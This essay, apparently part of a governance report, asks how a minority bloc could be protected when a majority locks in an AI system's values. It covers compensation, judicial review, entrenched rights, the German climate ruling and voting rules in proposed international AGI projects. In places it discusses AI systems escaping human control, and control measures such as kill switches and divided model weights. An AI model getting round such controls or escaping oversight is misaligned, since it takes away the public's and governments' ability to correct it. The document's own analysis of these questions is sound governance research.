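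The same team has since reported similar reactions elsewhere. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran describes research that also included Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. He reports that offers backfired even on issues that were not originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These studies extend the finding to other disputes, but they are not an independent check on it.

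If some of the 40 regard the AI system's values as sacred in this sense, the 60 might do better to give up something sacred of their own. For instance, both blocs could agree that the system will not declare either side's religion true. An apology might also calm people, but it would not change what the system enforces.

### Paying people who have lost their power

Compensation for a permanent loss has to continue as long as the loss does. In the first example, each of the 60 gains $10,000 a year and pays $8,000, for a net gain of $2,000. If a benefit next year is again worth 90 percent as much as the same benefit now, keeping the promise forever is worth $2,000/(1 − 0.9), or $20,000, to each of the 60.

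If the 40 could respond to a missed payment by ending the arrangement after one year, breaking the promise would be worth only $10,000, so the 60 would keep paying. If the 40 can do nothing, breaking it is worth $100,000. For purely self-interested people, paying is the better choice only if the 40 have at least an 89 percent chance of ending the arrangement after a missed payment. The 40 need to be paid because the arrangement is permanent, but its permanence also means they can't end it if the 60 stop paying, which removes the 60's main reason to pay.

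People often keep promises that nobody can enforce, but the 60 might break theirs even if they mean well. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, people should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation would not suffer. The 60 might sincerely conclude that their money would do more good elsewhere. Tomasik also thinks that deals are much harder to maintain once one faction controls everything.

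The children of the 40 have not agreed to anything. If their parents spend the money, the children inherit the loss without the compensation. If the payment continues but the bloc doubles in size, each person gets half as much.

It is also hard to say what would compensate someone born after the decision. Compensation usually restores people to a position they once had, but the grandchild of someone in the minority would never have lived under the old arrangement. She might grow up approving of the AI system's values and feel no loss, and her grandparents might consider that the worst part of theirs.

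### Ways to secure the payment

The 60 could pay all the compensation in advance. At the same discount rate, a loss of $9,000 a year forever is worth $90,000 to each of the 40, so each of the 60 would have to pay $60,000. That is less than the $100,000 each of them gains over time, but six times what each gains in the first year, so they might have to borrow. The 40 would then have the money before they lost their power, but whoever controls the AI system might later tax it away.

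A third party could hold the money instead. Ord suggests that both sides put money in escrow, and whoever breaks the deal forfeits theirs. This works when a court or another country can protect the third party, but if one AI system governs everywhere, the third party is under its power too.

The 60 could also build the payment into the AI system, which would then enforce the promise as firmly as it enforces their values. A fixed sum might become worthless, so a share of total income would be safer. The 40 would have to inspect the system before anyone switched it on, and the system would still have to interpret the promise in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

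Control may be better security than money. The 40 could hold a key that the system needs to keep working, and withhold it if payments stop. But this would let the 40 end the decision, so the 60 cannot give them this power and also insist on a decision that nobody can ever undo. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the future among competing groups is before any of them expands into space, though he doubts that an agreement made then would hold for billions of years.

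### Which losses can payment cover?

| Permanent loss | Closest replacement | What a secure payment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, when AI takes over a job | Income | Replace the wages, but not the work itself |
| Farmland | Similar land | Cover most of the loss |
| A home among friends | Another home | Cover it for people who agree to move |
| Teaching a religion | None | Soften the loss, or cause outrage |
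| A say in later decisions | None | Very little |

Payment works best when people can use it to pursue the same ends as before, or when they freely accept something else. If the loss also affects their descendants, the payment has to reach them too. If the AI system only made the 40 poorer, the 60 could in principle compensate them.

Yearly payments cannot safely make up for a permanent loss of all political power, even for people who care only about money, because the 40 need some power to make sure that the payments continue. For the same reason, the 40 should be wary of selling their votes on the tenth decision for an income that the 60 could later cut off.

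## Can courts and entrenched rights protect minorities from lock-in?

The 40 could ask for a right that the 60 cannot vote away, rather than for money. Judicial review lets judges refuse to apply a law that violates people's rights, and entrenchment makes those rights harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible. If the 60 chose an AI system that would stop the 40 from teaching their religion, a court could then block the choice, however many people had voted for it.

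### Waldron's case against judicial review

Waldron objects to strong judicial review, in which courts can stop a law from having effect. He has less against weak review, such as the British system, where judges can declare that a law is incompatible with human rights but it stays in force unless Parliament changes it. His argument applies to societies that meet four conditions:

1. Democratic institutions work reasonably well, including a legislature that all adults can vote for.
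2. The courts also work reasonably well, and judges are not representatives.
3. Most people and officials take individual and minority rights seriously.
4. People still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

He then asks who is more likely to decide questions about rights correctly, and who has the fairer claim to decide them. On the first question, he thinks the evidence is inconclusive or favors legislatures, because judges spend so much effort on precedent and the wording of old texts. In *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling, only a few paragraphs of a fifty-page opinion dealt with the moral issues. The House of Commons debate on abortion in 1966 filled about a hundred pages of the official record, and even opponents of the bill praised how respectfully others had listened to them. One good debate doesn't show how legislatures usually behave, especially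 since the parties had let their members vote freely on this bill. But courts have made serious mistakes too. American courts struck down about 170 labor laws between 1880 and 1935, and the Supreme Court allowed the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

Waldron thinks legislatures are clearly fairer than courts. If a citizen who dislikes a decision asks why those particular people made it, legislators can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing them, but nine appointed judges cannot. He concludes that elected representatives should have the final say if courts are no better at identifying rights.

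### Which minorities can courts help?

Waldron accepts that this argument does not hold for "discrete and insular" minorities, a phrase from a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court opinion. He means isolated groups that prejudice can keep from building coalitions. The 40 would qualify if the 60 were hostile or indifferent to their rights, but not if the two blocs honestly disagreed about what an AI system should value.

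Even then, a court helps only if its judges respect the minority more than legislators do. If the minority's sympathizers belong mainly to the elite, as supporters of judicial review often assume, a sympathetic judge can protect an unpopular group without fear of losing an election. But if the sympathizers are mostly ordinary people, elections give them influence over the legislature and none over the court. If nobody outside the minority cares about its rights, neither institution will help.

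Waldron also warns that relying on courts may discourage legislators from taking rights seriously themselves. American courts attacked racial segregation in the 1950s, but he thinks strong legislation, in the form of the Civil Rights Act, made the main difference.

### The case for a second veto

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should limit themselves to keeping the political process open and repairing it when it shuts a minority out. On this view, a court could strike down a law that stopped later voters from changing an AI system's values, but it should not choose those values itself.

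Ronald Dworkin thought that the authority of majority rule depends on rights. In his view, a vote has no authority over someone whom the other voters treat with contempt, even if they let her take part. If a court correctly strikes down a law that violates one of these rights, it makes the society more democratic. If the court is wrong, it harms democracy, but no more than a legislature that makes the same kind of mistake.

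Waldron replies that no society meets Dworkin's condition if everyone must hold the correct view of everyone else's rights. If people only have to take one another's rights seriously, a society can meet the condition even though its members disagree about what those rights are. He adds that it matters who decides, even when the dispute is about democracy. For example, a procedure that excluded women would be unfair even if it reached the right answer.

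Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends judicial review without claiming that courts know more about rights than legislatures. He compares it to requiring a jury to be unanimous to convict. Giving every juror a veto probably produces more mistakes overall, because more guilty people go free, but it also means fewer innocent people are convicted, which most of us consider the worse mistake. If violating a right is similarly worse than overprotecting one, it makes sense to let either the legislature or a court block a law that seems to violate rights.

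Fallon's case depends on several assumptions that he does not try to prove. He assumes that courts notice some dangers that legislators miss, for example because judges see how a law affects particular people. He also assumes that passing laws threatens rights more often than failing to pass them, that some rights matter more than others, and that the violations courts prevent outweigh the good laws they block. He sees no reason for a second veto when fundamental rights conflict, because protecting one person's right too much then means protecting another's too little. Both blocs might claim a fundamental right in the tenth vote.

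#### Hutchinson's reply

Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, objects that Fallon and Waldron both assume there are correct answers about rights, independent of democratic debate. Without such answers, nobody can count a court's mistakes, and institutions can only be compared by how democratic they are, a test on which courts do badly. He likes the idea of several vetoes but would give them to bodies that involve ordinary citizens. He also suggests that all fundamental laws might lapse every ten years, so that each generation could choose its own.

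*Rights, Mini-Publics, and Judicial Review (2022)* proposes a similar body, made up of randomly chosen citizens, to discuss and vote on disputed questions about basic political rights that would otherwise be decided by a bare majority of judges. It argues that a large legislature may express fewer views than its size suggests, because elected representatives often have good reason to support their party's platform instead of their own view of rights.

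A randomly selected body would help people who might change their minds after a good discussion, but it would do little for a fixed minority bloc, because the more closely the body represents the public, the more reliably it votes as the public would. If 100 people were drawn at random from a large population split 60 to 40, the smaller bloc would have only about a 2 percent chance of holding a majority. With nine people, the chance would be about 27 percent.

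### Does permanence change the balance?

Waldron's four conditions do not include the ability to correct mistakes. Part of his argument holds without it, because making a decision permanent does not make the vote on it less equal. But other parts of his argument do not apply well to permanent decisions.

He says people need to settle disputes about rights so they can act together, though nothing can close the issue for good. Opponents of an abortion law can keep arguing and repeal it later, but the tenth vote would close the issue for good.

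Waldron also rejects the common comparison between a constitution and Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so the Sirens could not lure him to his death. He thinks it makes sense to bind yourself against a temporary loss of judgment, but not against changing your mind about a question on which reasonable people disagree. Permanent AI values would prevent the 100 voters from acting on such a change of mind.

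His argument about fairness also doesn't justify the decision to people born after the tenth vote, who could not even help elect someone to change it. In an undergraduate thesis, *Defending the Majoritarian Case Against Judicial Review*, Verdin (2012) reads Waldron's right to participate as limiting majorities to decisions that a future majority can change. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that judges should make the permanent decision instead. Waldron's principles give a reason to keep the decision open, whether a majority or a court wants to close it.

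Permanence also strengthens Fallon's argument. Suppose a legislature considers 100 laws, 20 of which would violate rights. It misjudges one law in five, so it passes 4 of those 20 and blocks 16 of the 80 harmless ones. Now suppose a court can veto laws and errs independently at the same rate. Each mistake does one unit of harm per year, and people can correct a reversible mistake after one year. If each year's harm counts 90 percent as much as the previous year's, a permanent mistake does ten units of harm in total.

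| | Legislature alone | Legislature and court |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful laws that pass | 4 | 0.8 |
| Harmless laws blocked | 16 | 28.8 |
| Harm if all mistakes are reversible | 20 | 29.6 |
| Harm if harmful laws are permanent | 56 | 36.8 |
| Harm if all mistakes are permanent | 200 | 296 |

The court makes things worse when people can correct every mistake, but it helps when only the harmful laws are permanent. Permanence also changes Dworkin's comparison. If only the legislature's mistakes are permanent, a court's mistake is no longer as bad as a legislature's.

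The numbers are invented, and the court's benefit depends on its mistakes being independent of the legislature's. If judges share the legislators' prejudice against the 40, they will approve the same harmful laws, which is a version of Waldron's warning. Hutchinson would ask who decides that a law is harmful. One answer for permanent decisions, which needs no moral standard outside democracy, is that a mistake is a decision that a later majority would reverse if it could.

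The last row of the table is the most worrying for AI because, where development continues by default, a court that blocks a harmless safety law may cause permanent harm. The argument supports letting courts block permanent steps, but not giving them the same power over every law about AI.

### The German climate ruling

In the 2021 Neubauer case, Germany's Constitutional Court applied a similar idea to climate change. A 2019 law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, but it included no adequate plan for the years after that.

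Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. The Constitutional Court took this to mean that Germany must eventually become climate neutral, and so can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before then. By one official estimate, the country could emit about 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onward, and its climate law would have let it emit most of that by 2030.

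Nearly everything people do still causes some emissions. If Germany used up its emissions allowance early, a later government would have to restrict people's lives severely to meet the constitution's demands. The Court therefore held that a generous limit today can threaten people's future freedom, and that the state must spread the burden fairly over time. Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, calls this use of fundamental rights the cornerstone of the decision.

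According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Act was incompatible with fundamental rights only because it said too little about emission reductions after 2030. The Court rejected the other complaints, and the Ecologic Institute (2021) notes that it found no breach of the state's duty to protect people in the years up to 2030. The University of Victoria's *German Klimaklage (Neubauer, et al. v. Germany)* records that the Court could have declared the law void but chose a more modest remedy, giving the legislature until the end of 2022 to amend it. Parliament did so within months, raising the 2030 target to 65 percent and aiming for climate neutrality by 2045.

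The ruling also dealt with an objection based on the Kalkar decision, in which the Federal Constitutional Court had accepted flexible rules for nuclear power because detailed laws can fall behind new knowledge. The Court answered that the difficulty with climate change was making new developments possible at all, rather than keeping up with them. If people know in advance how far emissions must fall, they have time and a reason to find other ways to live and work.

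#### What would carry over to AI?

The general reasoning fits the tenth vote well. The people who decide first can use up the freedom to choose an AI system's values, just as they can use up the emissions allowance. A court could recognize this and require the 60 to show how later voters could revise the system, without itself deciding which values are best.

The legal details of the German case fit AI less well. The judges could rely on a constitutional duty to protect the environment, a statutory target, and an emissions estimate in gigatonnes. No comparable number measures how much freedom a new AI system leaves to later voters. The judges also had time, because emissions build up over decades, whereas a court could not order a legislature to produce a better plan for an AI system that had already escaped human control.

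Neubauer also conflicts with one of Fallon's assumptions, because the law in that case endangered rights by doing too little. A court that followed Neubauer might order a government to regulate AI companies more strictly, rather than block regulation. That could help when the default is rapid development.

### How firmly should a right be entrenched?

A right protects the 40 only as long as the 60 can't easily repeal it. Countries make this difficult to very different degrees:

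| Country | What can a later majority do? |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | Pass a law that conflicts with the Bill of Rights Act, which courts must still apply |
| Canada | Override many Charter rights for up to five years at a time |
| United States | Amend the Constitution, usually with two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states |
| Germany | Amend most of the constitution with two-thirds of both chambers, but not its core |

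The unamendable core of Germany's constitution includes human dignity and the basic principles of democracy. But the constitution also provides for the possibility that the German people will adopt a new one, and lawyers disagree about whether the core would bind them if they did.

In Canada, a legislature can declare that a law applies "notwithstanding" certain Charter rights. Waldron dislikes the wording because it makes legislators seem to reject those rights when they may only disagree with judges about what the rights mean. The override expires unless the legislature renews it, so voters can elect a different legislature before then. It also can't be applied to the right to vote or to regular elections, which people need to undo an override.

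This is a sensible compromise for ordinary laws, but it would not work for the tenth decision, because the 60 would need to override the right only once. If they used the five years to switch on an AI system that nobody could change, the right would return too late.

#### The paradox

Suppose the 100 voters entrench a rule that no AI system may enforce values that later voters cannot change. If nobody can repeal this rule, it prevents one kind of lock-in but is itself another. Waldron would find this suspicious, since he wrote in an earlier book that people who entrench a right show "self-assurance and mistrust", because they trust their own wording and doubt the judgment of everyone who comes later.

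Fallon replies that entrenchment need not be an insult. People deciding whether to form a political community may reasonably refuse to join without some guarantees, as the 40 might. Some rights, such as voting and free speech, may also be necessary for later decisions to be democratic. And people can set up a safeguard while their legislature is healthy, in case it deteriorates.

The best answer to the paradox is that a rule protecting future choice differs from a rule fixing what people must choose. Suppose an AI system could enforce any of ten sets of values. If voters make one set permanent, all later generations have one option, whereas if they ban permanence, each generation has ten. Under the ban, a majority that loves the first set can't stop the next generation from voting, but it can keep that set for centuries by voting for it again each time.

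The distinction is imperfect. A rule that "later voters" must be able to decide has to define who counts as a voter, and that definition could settle whether digital minds ever get a vote. Somebody also has to interpret the rule. If an AI system does so and nobody can correct it, its interpretation becomes locked in.

A ban on permanence would not stop the majority of 60 from winning every vote. To keep teaching their religion, the minority of 40 would need a second right, such as freedom of religion, which does limit what a majority can choose. That right still leaves each person free to decide what to believe, so it closes off much less than a compulsory creed would.

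Fallon thinks absolute entrenchment may be more troubling than a rule that a supermajority can change. For most rights, that is a good reason to allow amendments. But if two-thirds of voters could repeal the ban on permanent decisions, they would need that majority only once to end all later votes. The case for an unamendable rule is therefore strongest when a single breach would be irreversible and the rule covers little else.

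### Can courts stop power from passing to AI?

Courts in the United States might also act when Congress gives away its lawmaking power, which the nondelegation doctrine forbids. Froomkin (2024), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive*, argues that the doctrine exists to stop Congress from losing that power, not to stop it from using agencies. On that reading, a law that let an AI system write rules would be acceptable if Congress could easily change those rules, and much harder to defend if it could not.

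Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, describes why it may be hard for Congress to take power back from a president. Congress can delegate a power with a simple majority and the president's signature. But a president who wants to keep it can veto the repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. Two Supreme Court justices raised this problem during oral argument in the tariff case. If Congress gave a president control over AI police, a majority might regret it the next year and be unable to reverse it, even if the system worked as intended.

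So stopping such a delegation at the start would help, but courts have rarely done so. Coenen (2026) writes in *The Shaky Structural Foundations of the New Nondelegation Doctrine* that the nondelegation doctrine has placed only minimal limits on Congress for most of its history, although the Supreme Court is now rethinking it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy program that a private company helps a federal agency run.

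Under a related doctrine, the government may not give a private actor governmental authority without supervising it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). This could matter if a company's AI system decided who received benefits or whom the police arrested. Officials who can inspect and overrule the system's decisions might satisfy the doctrine. If they could no longer understand or correct the system, they would be supervising it only formally. The doctrine would not apply to a system that the government built and ran itself.

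### What a court cannot do

Courts usually act only when somebody sues. In the German case, Winter notes, the claimants included minors and adults, most of them in Germany and some in Bangladesh and Nepal. They argued about their own rights, because people not yet born cannot bring a case. The Court dismissed the complaints of two environmental associations as inadmissible. If an AI company kept its plans secret, the people with most to lose might not know they had a reason to sue.

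The order must also bind the right people. Constitutional rights in the United States mostly restrict the government, so a company that built a superintelligence might not violate any of them. A legislature could extend the rule to companies, but then the 40 would again depend on the 60 to pass it.

A court also needs others to obey it, because judges have no army. Germany's government complied because it accepted the Court's authority. If one faction controlled AI systems that did the work of soldiers and police, it could ignore a ruling. Judges also become more cautious in emergencies, and a race to build superintelligence could easily look like one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who usually defends judicial review, warned people not to expect too much from the courts in a crisis.

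Finally, a national court can't stop a project abroad. The German judges held that Germany had to cut its own emissions even though it could not halt climate change alone, and each tonne it avoided still helped a little. A ban on permanent AI systems in one country might help much less, because a single system built elsewhere could lock in values for everyone.

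## Whom would the proposed voting rules for advanced AI protect?

People who can't stop an AI project in another country might still get a vote in it. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out voting rules for an organization in which several governments would develop AGI together and eventually build superintelligence. Its members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside it. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the US make the rest.

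### The arithmetic of the AGI project

Votes would be allocated by share of ownership. The US would hold 52 percent. Eight other founders would together hold 15 percent: the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the US, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important for making advanced chips. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models. Half of that would be split equally among those countries and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be offered for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

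An ordinary decision needs more than half the votes. A major one needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include limits on the AI's alignment target, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

Suppose that every share carries a vote and that only countries outside the founding group hold the last 33 percent.

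| | Share of votes | Share of world population | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | about 4% | Decides alone | Can block alone |
| Eight other founders | 15% | about 5% | Cannot stop the US | Any four can block |
| Everyone else | 33% | about 91% | Cannot stop the US | Cannot block alone |

On ordinary decisions, every country except the US is in the position of the 40. Even if they all vote together, they lose 52 to 48.

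The nine founders have 67 percent of the votes on major decisions, so they can pass one without anyone else if they all agree. Blocking a decision takes more than 33⅓ percent, and everyone else, about 7.5 billion people, has only 33 percent. They could block a decision if one founder joined them, since each of the eight smaller founders would have nearly 2 percent if they divided their 15 percent evenly. But nearly all the non-founding countries, from China to Brazil, would have to vote together. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, with about 1 percent of the world's people, could block the same decision by themselves. India would have about 1 percent of the votes unless it bought more.

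The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. Deployment and the project's safety policy would need two-thirds of the votes, but training would not. If building a superintelligence could be enough to put it beyond human control, the US might be able to take that irreversible step by an ordinary vote, as long as the safety policy allowed it. Deciding whether a country is in good standing is also a major decision, so the founders could together strip a country of that status and shut it out of trade in AI. Because the founders decide who qualifies for the 10 percent, that share is not guaranteed.

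#### Shares without votes

The draft treaty that MacAskill attaches to the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the proposal's separate requirement that six founders agree. It also gives companies no votes for the shares they buy.

If only voting shares count toward the total, the US would reach two-thirds by itself once 22 percent of the shares carried no votes, because its 52 percent is two-thirds of the remaining 78. This could happen on the first day, while the 23 percent was still unsold, or later if companies bought nearly all of it. Under the draft treaty, the US alone could then choose the limits on the AI's values. Under the main proposal, it would still need five other founders to agree. A treaty based on the plan should keep that requirement.

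#### Why accept such unequal votes?

MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The US leads in AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative is that it dominates AGI through its companies or a national project. He leaves out China because he presumes the US would not accept it, and Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. Non-member countries in good standing would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty.

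MacAskill's judgment about the US has some precedent. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) cites the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and failed to get the US to join without weighted voting. But MacAskill is not confident in his plan, and he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote about it.

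Feasibility is a reason to prefer this plan to a project run by the US alone, but it doesn't show that the plan protects the people it leaves out. Even to block a major decision, those people would need at least one founder to take their side. If a proposed alignment target would restrict a religion common in South Asia but rare in the founding countries, the founders might not notice the problem, or might not care enough to delay the project over it.

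The smaller founders would have better protection, because MacAskill doesn't rely on votes alone. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. Each founder would count equally under these measures, so four small countries could withhold the weights from the US. If a single government could use the kill switches on its own, each founder would in practice have a veto over everything. MacAskill suspects that the US would refuse this.

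### Other ways to distribute the power to block

#### Fixed votes for each country

The first project to build superintelligence might get so far ahead that it became a world government in practice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that this possibility strengthens the case for giving each country in the project a fixed number of votes. A country could take control under one vote per person by creating digital citizens, while one vote per country would give people in each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power as Americans.

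Fixed votes avoid both problems but can go badly out of date, as Forethought acknowledges. Suppose a country has 40 percent of both the people and the votes, and its population grows tenfold while other countries' populations stay the same. It would then have 87 percent of the people, but the other countries could still outvote it 60 to 40 every time.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a vote of the whole world. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. Comparing these multiples is a reasonable way to estimate how many moral views are heard, but a poor way to measure protection, because the second step would give more than 7 billion people a vote.

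MacAskill proposes a convention on the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. His proposal would give countries other than the US even less formal power. Once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the US would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to help draft treaties on matters such as space resources and the rights of digital minds. Their delegates could give advice and refuse to sign, but MacAskill thinks the US would probably still make the final decisions.

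#### Votes for shareholders

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government, probably the US, could still block dangerous products. Other governments could regulate them only within their own borders.

Some shares might carry many more votes than others. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an ordinary share has one vote and a special share, perhaps for founders, has 1,000. If 99 of 100 voters held one ordinary share each and the last held one special share, that person could outvote all the others by 1,000 to 99. Even if every share carried the same number of votes, people with more money would have more votes, and Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He replies that most realistic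 alternatives would give them even less.

He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Ownership of a project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would be more unequal, at 0.96.

By the same method, votes in MacAskill's project would score about 0.60 if each group's votes were spread evenly among its people. But the US would win every ordinary vote, so power over those decisions would be as unequal as in a project that belonged only to Americans. A group can therefore always lose even when votes are distributed fairly evenly.

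#### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Steve Bannon was also an early supporter, and more than 71,000 people have now signed.

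Either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place by withholding their support. This would protect people who fear a permanent mistake. But people who would rather take the risk, such as someone dying of a disease that AI might cure, could be outvoted for as long as the ban lasted.

The text doesn't define "broad" or "strong", or specify which public has to agree. If strong support meant two-thirds of the world's people, China and India together could withhold it but the US could not. If it meant two-thirds in every country, just over a third of New Zealanders could withhold it. In polling that Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 5 percent of people supported the status quo and 64 percent agreed with the statement, so the ban itself would narrowly fail if it needed a two-thirds majority.

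The statement also sets no limits on the AI's values. If scientists thought a system was controllable and 67 of the 100 voters supported it, the other 33 would have no further protection.

#### A constitution from public deliberation

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says that people around the world should "democratically decide" the limits and defaults of AI systems, but acknowledges that the company did not yet know how they could do so.

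In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist who studies citizens' assemblies, proposes that AI companies ask the public what AI should do and what it should never do. Several companies could ask through their own products, which each reach about a billion people. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, and people would then discuss it online. Later, citizens' assemblies and referendums could lead to a global assembly with the power to amend or replace the constitution.

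The constitution would not be enforceable in court. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though many countries violate it. So it would not enable a minority to block a deployment or a majority to force a minority to obey. But Landemore expects countries that refuse to take part to face consequences, such as losing access to joint safety research or chips, and a dissenting country might find it hard to go without these.

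Landemore would publish results by region to show where people disagree, for example about whether privacy or economic development should come first. This helps people whose views are common in at least one region. A group that makes up 10 percent of every region would still be easy to overlook, like the evenly spread minority in Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution. The AI models might also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's.

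### When democratic AI means the majority's AI

Better representation would not necessarily help minorities. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, distinguishes two ideas of democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government without forcing one view of the good life on one another. In a homogenizing democracy, the majority's values become everyone's values. Masley imagines a town where 80 percent of people are Catholic and 10 percent are Muslim, and the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on everything built there, the Muslims probably won't be able to build it.

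Masley expects that letting the public vote on AI models' values would make the models much more conservative than many supporters of democratic AI would like. In one poll he cites, more Americans had a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy. He would rather let communities with radically different values each have their own powerful models.

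This leaves the default values of the most popular models to their developers, who also hold minority views. Masley openly prefers those views to the majority's on many questions. His position is reasonable as long as people can choose a different product. But he makes an exception for a future in which AI determines nearly everything that happens on Earth, when he thinks even the Taliban's opinions would be relevant. The tenth decision is that case. The 40 could not use a separate model, and letting the developers choose would impose a minority's values on all 100 people.

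People who share control also have to work with others whose views they find offensive. Masley quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, about a nine-member ethics board that Google set up to oversee its technology. People campaigned against one member, a conservative who had made remarks that Suleyman calls transphobic and homophobic. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Members of a body that represented the whole world would disagree much more deeply.

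### When would renegotiation come too late?

MacAskill's draft treaty makes the AGI project's rules temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought supports temporary rules because it thinks people will design better institutions after more time to think, with AGI's help.

He borrows the idea from Intelsat, an international organization that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the interim rules guaranteed it more than half. But it had promised to renegotiate, and new agreements in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent.

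Intelsat's members all expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the US was trading away influence it thought it would lose anyway. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. Forethought points out that if American dominance in AI grows over time, the US may be less willing to make such a trade.

The United Nations shows how a planned review can fail. Each of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto the Council's decisions. According to the Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion*, many founding countries regarded this veto as temporary and expected a conference to reconsider it in 1955. The conference never took place. As Sharei explains, all five must also ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, so each can protect its own veto.

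MacAskill's draft has the same weakness. The US can block amendments to the treaty, because they count as major decisions, and the draft doesn't specify what happens if the members miss their deadline. Similarly, the International Monetary Fund requires 85 percent of the votes to change its members' quotas, which determine their votes, and only the US has enough votes to block a change alone.

#### Five years could be too long

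After AGI, a leading group of countries might pull away from the rest within a few years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models economies that grow faster as they get bigger, because they can use their output to create more AI workers. Suppose the leading group starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 18 percent a year, while the rest start with 40 percent and grow at 12 percent. If each side's growth rate then rises in proportion to its output, the leaders have 68 percent of world output after three years and 86 percent after five. By the time the members renegotiated, the other countries would have much less to bargain with.

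Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much. The example also leaves out trade and copying. Forethought thinks copying could let other countries keep up unless the leaders made a concerted effort to prevent it. The AGI project would make part of that effort for safety reasons, by guarding its models closely and banning rival training runs. But selling access to its AI would help other countries keep up.

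The smaller founders would also have reason to worry. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later form their own bloc and outgrow the remaining 25.

#### Making a renewal date count

Renegotiation protects the weaker side only while the stronger side still needs something from it. MacAskill's convention is better timed than his treaty, because it would meet before he expects any country to become far more powerful than all the others. Countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment could still threaten to withhold it. But a month is very little time, and the US might stop needing that equipment soon after signing.

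If the talks fail and the temporary rules continue, the US can keep its 52 percent by rejecting every alternative. If the project loses its permission to train and deploy models, the US has a reason to compromise. Any four founders could then hold out for better terms, though they might use that power for themselves rather than for countries outside the project. The expiry date would be enforceable only while the kill switches and divided weights worked and the US could not rebuild the system without its partners.

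Under the temporary rules, the founders could take steps that even a successful renegotiation couldn't reverse, such as releasing a model's weights or deploying a superintelligence whose values nobody could change. If every country later got a fair vote in the project, the most important decisions would already have been made.

MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. A stricter treaty would forbid any permanent step until the countries outside the founding group had helped write the final rules. That would protect far more people than adjusting the vote shares, but the US would have to give up more, which by MacAskill's reasoning makes it less likely to join.
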